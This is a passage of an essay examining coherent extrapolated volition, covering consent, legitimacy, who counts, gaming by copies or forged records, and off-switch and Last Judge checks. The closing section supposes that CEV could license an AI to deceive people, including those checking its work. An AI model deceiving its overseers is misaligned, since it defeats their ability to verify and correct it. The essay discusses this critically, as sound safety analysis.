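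An AI that gave up scanning to protect people's brains could create far more simulated persons than one that scanned them. With a perfect scan of Fred, it could start from one model of him. If it had only his letters, it might find a thousand different models that fitted them equally well and run them all to see what they agreed on. Fifty years of reflection would then take 50,000 person-years instead of 50.

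## Consent, inclusion and legitimacy

Even if the AI kept Ana's loss of faith secret and never created a simulated person, she might object to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) because nobody had asked her. The AI will help decide the rules she lives under, and she may wonder what gives it, or the people who built it, the right to do so. This is a question of *legitimacy*, or whether the people subject to a decision have good reason to accept the decision-maker's right to make it.

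### Four things Ana could claim

Ana could mean several things by saying that the AI should include her:

- it should weigh her interests, so that harm to her counts against a plan
- it should represent her own mind, so that what she in particular values affects the result
- it should ask her
- it should let her refuse

People's interests can be protected without their being consulted, as when a court acts on behalf of a newborn. People can also be consulted without having any influence, as when a company asks its customers for their opinions and then ignores them.

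| What the AI does | Weighs her interests? | Represents her own mind? | Asks her? | Lets her refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans her brain without permission | Only if it aims to | Yes, in great detail | No | No |
| Infers her values from her records | Only if it aims to | Roughly, if she has left enough traces | No | No |
| Studies a sample that leaves her out | Only if it aims to | Only as far as she resembles the people in it | No | No |
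| Scans her after she agrees | Only if it aims to | Yes, in great detail | Yes | Yes, she can refuse the scan |

Scanning's only advantage over inference or sampling is that it represents a person's mind more accurately. No method guarantees that the AI will weigh her interests, since it could represent her mind perfectly and still give them no weight. The AI could also ask for her consent and accept a refusal without scanning her brain.

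### The inclusion argument

Someone who thinks fairness requires the AI to read everyone could argue as follows:

- CEV has authority over everyone only because it includes everyone.
- CEV includes a person only if her own mind is one of its inputs.
- The AI must therefore read everyone's mind.

Yudkowsky would not accept the first premise as stated. He writes that a CEV "has no moral authority", and that he would have no duty to change his opinions if it disagreed with him. He presents it as a way for programmers with an absurd amount of power to avoid being jerks. But his view implies only that Ana need not agree with the AI. If the AI abolished ageing, her life would change whether or not she accepted its authority, so she could still demand that its makers justify themselves to her.

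Yudkowsky argues for counting everyone with the example of Dennis, who thinks he should own the world. You might want the programmers to ignore Dennis and give the world to you, but Yudkowsky would delete your name from any advice before reading it. You would have to recommend a general policy, and counting everybody is an obvious choice. Arbital adds that people can agree on a method while disagreeing about the answer. Two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron can both accept an experiment, especially before they see the result. These are good reasons to count everyone, but they leave open how the AI should learn what people want.

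The second premise is ambiguous. Every living person's mind is an input to the formula that defines CEV, so the definition includes Ana even if the AI knows nothing about her. But the argument works only if her mind is also an input to the AI's estimate. There is some reason to require this. If the AI studied a sample that left Ana out, its estimate would be the same even if she valued completely different things, so it seems odd to say that she played a part in it.

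Yudkowsky wrote that he would enjoy knowing that his own details and choices had affected the extrapolation, because this would give "a sense of meaning and participation", but he guessed that CEV could work without it. He was answering a question about how accurate the extrapolation had to be, so by "work" he presumably meant producing a good result. A good sample might do that without Ana, but the result could still lack legitimacy.

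Predicting what people would choose is different from getting their consent. Imagine that a pollster can predict elections perfectly, so a government cancels the vote and installs the predicted winner. The country gets the leader it would have chosen, but many people would object even if they trusted the pollster. When citizens vote, they give the winner the right to govern and can take it away at the next election, whereas the pollster has only found out how they would have voted.

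The inclusion argument supports giving everyone a chance to speak, but not scanning everyone. If the AI scanned everyone, people would have supplied data, as in a poll, without deciding anything. If inclusion matters because it makes the result accurate, a good sample and a careful search for rare objections may do nearly as well as scanning everyone. If it matters because people should help to authorise the rules they live under, the AI has to ask them.

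### Asking for permission

Asking each of the world's 8.2 billion people to agree to a brain scan, at an hour per conversation, would take a million human interviewers about four years if each worked 2,000 hours a year. An AI could hold the conversations simultaneously, so most of the delay would come from reaching people and giving them time to think. Some people would refuse, and if one in a hundred did, that would be 82 million people.

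If people refuse to take part, the AI's response should depend on what they are refusing. A woman who refuses a scan may be happy to talk. If she doesn't want the AI to study her at all, it can still weigh her interests, because it knows that people generally dislike pain and want their children to be safe. It should not leave her out of the extrapolation. Excluding her would bias the result and put pressure on everyone else, since people who must agree to a scan in order to count are not free to refuse.

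Letting people refuse the outcome is harder. If everyone had a veto over new background rules, a single person could keep the rest of humanity ageing, and the people who died as a result would not have agreed to that either. Yudkowsky once wanted to rule out even the smallest effect on a person without consent, but he later became unsure because so much of human life consists of such effects. Democracies also bind people who voted against the government, but those people had a vote and can campaign to change the result.

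### Presuming consent

The AI might skip the conversations and presume that Ana would agree to a scan if she understood how much good it would do. But CEV is supposed to find out what a better-informed Ana would want, so the AI would be relying on CEV's result to justify collecting the data for it.

This is not always circular, because the AI could know whether someone would consent to a scan before it knew what else they would want. Perhaps Ana's letters make it obvious that she would welcome a scan. The AI could then explain the scan to her, and she would say yes. It would need to presume her consent only if it couldn't reach her, or if she would refuse even after hearing the explanation. Yudkowsky thinks such a refusal is final between humans. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He doesn't extend this rule to a superintelligence, because he bases it on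 the fact that humans extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. An AI might not have these faults, but people would have little opportunity to find out if it had to scan everyone before doing anything else.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised a more general objection in the 1970s. John Rawls had argued that principles of justice are the ones people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is not a contract. If a man would have sold you a painting for $100 on Monday, before he discovered that it was valuable, that doesn't entitle you to take it for $100 on Wednesday.

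A defender of CEV could object that the man would have agreed only because he was ignorant, whereas CEV asks what people would agree to if they knew more. But suppose he would sell the painting for $10,000 even if he knew everything about it. You still may not take it while he is out and leave the money on the table.

The defender would do better to give up the claim that anyone has consented. What a well-informed person would agree to is evidence of what she cares about, and sometimes that evidence is enough to justify acting. Surgeons operate on an unconscious accident victim because she can't answer, waiting could kill her, and nearly everybody would want the operation. The same reasoning is a convincing defence of deflecting an asteroid when there is no time for a referendum. It doesn't justify scanning everyone, because most people can answer, and many would object.

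An accurate prediction may also be a poor substitute for a decision. In one online discussion, a reader was uneasy that CEV would be perfected and then imposed without feedback from the people whose lives it was meant to improve. A defender replied that feedback is just information, most of which the AI could predict, but accepted that a decision people have made is different from one they would predictably make. There are therefore some things, the defender agreed, that an AI should not do until people have made the choice. For example, a man who is certain that his girlfriend will agree to marry him still has to ask her.

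Another participant compared the AI to an automatic steering system in a car travelling at 250 miles an hour, where a human hand on the wheel would only cause a crash. The comparison is a reason not to consult people during an emergency, but it has less force when the AI is choosing rules that will last for centuries.

Yudkowsky expects that as people become wiser, their decisions will come closer to their volitions, until they can take over from CEV and settle what they want by direct vote. CEV would then resemble a guardianship that ends when the child grows up, except that the law fixes the age of adulthood, while under CEV the AI itself would judge when humanity was ready.

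### People without power or records

The standard extrapolation base includes babies, uncontacted peoples, and any frozen patients whom future doctors could revive. None of them can vote on anything at present. Arbital gives several reasons for counting them. Ignoring powerless people who are alive seems worse than ignoring those who are dead, and the living will have to live in the future that the AI shapes. Their relatives might take offence if the AI left them out. "Everyone now alive" is also a simple boundary that people could agree on without much negotiation.

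These reasons are not equally good. A baby has relatives who would protest, but the relatives of an uncontacted people are just as isolated. Arbital leaves out animals and the dead partly because they can't protest or withdraw their support, but babies can't do so either. The better reason to count babies is that they will have to live with the result.

One reader of the Arbital page doubted that equal weight for everyone alive was such a natural boundary. Other people might want to count everyone who has ever lived, include future generations, or weight people by their current influence. To avoid a fight over AI, it might make more sense to give each person just enough influence to keep them from opposing the project. Equal weight would take a great deal of influence away from researchers, investors and regulators, who are well placed to cause trouble. Another critic noted that such a bargain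 would greatly over-represent heads of state and the employees of AI companies. It might prevent conflict, but it would give Ana little reason to accept the result. Equal inclusion is easier to defend as fair than as a way to prevent conflict.

Including people does not make it easy to learn what they want. A perfect scan of a six-month-old would not reveal the adult she will become, because that depends on the language she learns and the people who raise her. Yudkowsky points out that the plan for babies to become ordinary adults is in their genes and their parents' minds, not in their own minds. If an AI extrapolated from a baby's present mind alone, it might turn her into a very capable infant. The AI can weigh a baby's interests, but it has to rely on other people's ideas of how she should grow up.

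Learning from records works worst for people who leave few of them. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications technology, estimated that about 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025, more than a quarter of humanity. Many of them appear in censuses and clinic files, but these records reveal little about what they think. An AI that filled the gaps with typical opinions from the internet would attribute other people's views to them. It could make the same mistake with people who go online only to watch videos.

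Scanning would record a herder who cannot write and a professor with forty years of publications in equal detail, which is its best claim to fairness. But an AI that speaks the herder's language could correct much of the imbalance in written records by visiting him and talking for a few days, as long as it spent the most time with the people whose records were thinnest. The herder might also have good reason to distrust strangers who came to scan his brain.

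The AI could not talk with uncontacted peoples, since visitors could infect them with diseases to which they have no immunity. Some of these groups also refuse contact fairly clearly, by driving outsiders away. The AI would have to rely on what it knew about people in general and about neighbouring groups. It could also avoid changes that would affect uncontacted peoples unless the benefit was as obvious as that of deflecting an asteroid.

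### Copies and forged records

Anyone who knows how the AI counts people may try to cheat. In the story that opens the 2010 thread, Dr. Evil learns that his rivals will start CEV in a week. He can turn a brain into software, but he has storage for only a few hundred brains. He makes a trillion copies of his own and gives each a slightly different experience so that they count as separate people. Because the copies are nearly identical, he can compress them into little more space than one takes up. If CEV gave every mind equal weight, today's 8.2 billion people would have about 0.8 per cent of the total weight.

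Scanning would not expose the fraud, since each copy really would have a mind to scan. The attack works on the extrapolation base, and the readers of the story found it hard to define the base in a way that stops Dr. Evil without harming anybody else:

- The AI could give less weight to minds that resemble others. But then a large majority of people who thought alike would shrink almost to a single vote, while a few cranks would gain enormous influence.
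- It could count only people born without technological help, but this would exclude anyone conceived by IVF.
- It could use the population at some past date. But if it is unfair to gain influence by copying yourself, one commenter asked, why is it fair for groups that had more children in the previous century to gain influence?
- It could extrapolate all possible humans instead of the existing ones, but someone would have to define which possible minds were human, and the definition could determine the result.

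A past cutoff date seems the most practical of these options, and it would at least prevent anyone from making copies after hearing about the plan. Another reader noticed that it would not stop Dr. Evil from killing everyone who disagreed with him before the extrapolation began. It also would not settle how to count software people in a future where they routinely split and merge.

People could also fake the evidence. A government could easily use language models to fill the internet with diaries by invented citizens who adore it. These would fool an AI that only counted documents. An AI would be harder to fool if it checked who wrote each document and why, and whether other records showed that the supposed author existed. Real people can mislead it too. Yudkowsky hoped that nobody, himself included, would understand how their own choices affected the extrapolation well enough to be tempted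 to manipulate it.

One argument for scanning is that a brain is harder to fake than a diary, so ordinary people would find it harder to cheat. But a government that controls the schools can change what children believe, and a scan would record the result. The extrapolation might undo some of this by giving people the facts their teachers had kept from them. Scanning would also give the operators of the scanners more opportunity to cheat, because they could alter the recordings.

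### A say over what concerns you

Counting everyone honestly might still leave individuals in danger. Thomas Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) examines a version of CEV in which each person has a delegate in an imaginary parliament. The delegates negotiate over what kind of AI should come next. They have to bargain as if a lottery would settle the vote, giving each delegate some chance of getting their way completely. This rule is meant to protect minorities, because without it a narrow majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

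Now suppose that 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create a hell for all the others. For one of those others, a good future is worth 1 and hell is worth −100. The lottery is then worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

The lottery is worth less than 0, so the other delegates would accept a future worth 0 to avoid it. Yudkowsky concludes in a 2023 note on Arbital that the 1 per cent could demand all of humanity's resources in return for doing no harm. If the AI can devise a worse hell, valued at −10,000, the lottery is worth −99.01, and the others would be better off accepting a certain −99, which is nearly as bad as the original hell. Cederborg assumes that the fanatics would take such a deal, preferring a near-certain lesser punishment to a small chance of the greatest one.

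Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to reject the lottery as a starting point. He added that anyone who could not reliably spot such a problem was not smart enough to implement CEV, and that this might include him.

Cederborg thinks the problem isn't limited to the lottery. In any AI that does what a group wants, one person has almost no influence over which wishes about her the AI adopts, since billions of others outweigh her. He proposes that the AI should count a wish about a person only if it expresses concern for her well-being or she would approve of counting it. Under ordinary CEV, Steve is safe from Fred because Fred would renounce his hatred on reflection. If Fred wouldn't, Steve's safety depends on whether enough other people would object. Under Cederborg's rule, the AI ignores Fred's wish because Steve wouldn't approve of counting it.

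It can be hard to tell which wishes are about Steve. If he plays the drums at midnight, his neighbour's wish for silence is about her own sleep, but the AI can grant it only by interfering with him. A zealot who wants to hurt Steve to save his soul might claim to be concerned for his well-being. Cederborg expects any common-sense reading of the rule to prevent the horrors in his example. He is probably right about torture, but common sense won't settle every dispute like the one between Steve and his neighbour.

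Yudkowsky resisted a similar request in 2004, when a reader wanted CEV to protect individuals from the majority. He replied that a collective procedure could later give individuals control over their own lives, but a procedure built on individual control couldn't later be made collective. He also thought if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong. He expected the successor to the initial dynamic to include a bill of rights, but he wanted it to come from humanity's volition.

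This is a good argument for keeping the initial dynamic short. But Cederborg's example shows how much someone could lose if humanity's volition failed to provide the protection. A narrow rule that stops the AI from adopting other people's wishes to torment someone would be unlikely to cause comparable harm, even if it were badly drafted and permanent.

Cederborg's demand supports the claim that everyone must be scanned more strongly than the inclusion argument does. The AI has to know whether Steve himself would approve, and it can't learn that from a sample of other people. But it can ask him, and if it can't reach him, it can assume he would not approve, which protects him even if it has never learned anything about him.

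### Whether humanity has a common goal

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, object to the very search for a shared objective. They reject the idea that people have a deep, perhaps hidden objective in common and that all their disagreements ultimately come from misunderstanding. They cite Yudkowsky's essay in connection with the difficulty of discovering an objective that everyone's better self would endorse. In their view, societies contain conflicts that no amount of argument would remove, and they hold together by managing them. An AI that aimed at a common goal might impose one group's values on the others.

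The criticism is only partly fair to CEV. Yudkowsky expects better information and clearer thinking to remove many disagreements, but CEV is meant to leave people alone where they still disagree. Humanity's volition might even be to replace the AI with a constitution or a legislative procedure, which would be another way of managing conflict.

The objection is stronger as a point about legitimacy. Two villages might share a river and argue about the water every summer. If an AI predicts the agreement they would reach after long negotiations and opens the sluices accordingly, each village gets the amount of water it would have accepted, but neither has promised the other anything. In a dry year, they will have no agreement to appeal to and no experience negotiating one.

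Leibo and colleagues also discuss rules that people follow without being able to state them, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. Groups maintain these rules through approval and disapproval, and one person usually can't change how strangers treat each other. An AI might therefore learn more about them by watching people together than by scanning each brain. But Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that existing rules are not always good. A village may have avoided conflict for centuries by keeping its women silent. CEV would ask what the women would want if they knew more and could speak freely, while a theory that looks only at how people manage to live together might not ask this.

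### Checking the result

Yudkowsky considered appointing a *Last Judge*, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would approve or reject the predicted outcome before the AI acted. He thought programmers could have an off switch to keep the AI from going ahead, but that if they adjusted a running CEV to get a result they liked, they would be taking over the world.

People who can use an off switch often enough can choose the outcome with it. Choosing one outcome from n possibilities takes log₂(n) bits of information, so the three attempts that Yudkowsky would allow the programmers give them about 1.6 bits of influence over the future. Sixteen attempts would give them 4 bits, and with a few hundred they could probably find a future that suited them very well.

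Even a single check can tempt a judge to override a good outcome. Arbital describes ancient Greeks who build a CEV and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle in the result. If they override it, they lose the moral progress that CEV was supposed to provide, but if they refuse to look, a programming error may turn them into paperclips. Yudkowsky adds that many American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from the marriages between black and white people that were common by 2000. A judge's horror is therefore weak evidence that the outcome is wrong. The check is still useful for catching gross failures, because a judge would easily recognise a world of paperclips.

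Arbital suggests limiting the temptation by letting only one volunteer judge see the predicted future and letting only a yes or no leave the room. The judge might sit among explosives that go off if the answer is no. The predicted future might also contain things that would damage or manipulate the mind of anyone who saw them. Because the judge would see only the outcome, they could miss people the AI had overlooked. A pleasant future could depend on a change that 8,200 people would find unbearable, and nobody would notice this from a glance.

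Another proposal on Arbital would give a veto to the people who contributed to the project. The AI would extrapolate their volitions separately and check whether they would accept what humanity as a whole wanted. If they would not, the AI would repeat the extrapolation without the parts of people that would ignore everyone else if they had unchecked power. If the contributors would reject that result too, the AI would shut down. The proposal is meant for cases where most of humanity would happily create and enslave artificial people. Arbital's defence is that people do not have to let others use what they built in a way that would make them regret building it. That is reasonable, but Ana has no such veto, and she is more likely to accept the arrangement if somebody outside the project can check the AI's work.

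Outsiders could check some parts of a scan fairly easily by having two independent teams record the same volunteer's brain and compare the results. But the teams could not publish the recordings without exposing everything in them, and agreement about the wiring would not show that the AI had interpreted it correctly. The volunteer could not check the scan either, because they would not know what their own neurons look like.

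An inference from public records is easier to check, because other people can read the same records and see whether they reach the same conclusion. Conversation has the further advantage that Ana could keep her own copy of what she said and complain if the AI's summary was wrong.

*Position* (2026) argues for holding AI to standards higher than people's actual behaviour, starting with things that people can already check. It proposes a minimum standard of accuracy, competence, honesty and predictable rules, which almost any set of goals would need in order to succeed. Researchers can already check an AI's factual claims against the facts, but they have nothing against which to check claims about humanity's extrapolated volition. The paper would also prevent CEV from overriding honesty. Otherwise, CEV would permit an AI to deceive people, possibly including those checking its work, if it concluded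 that an idealised humanity would approve of some kindly deception.
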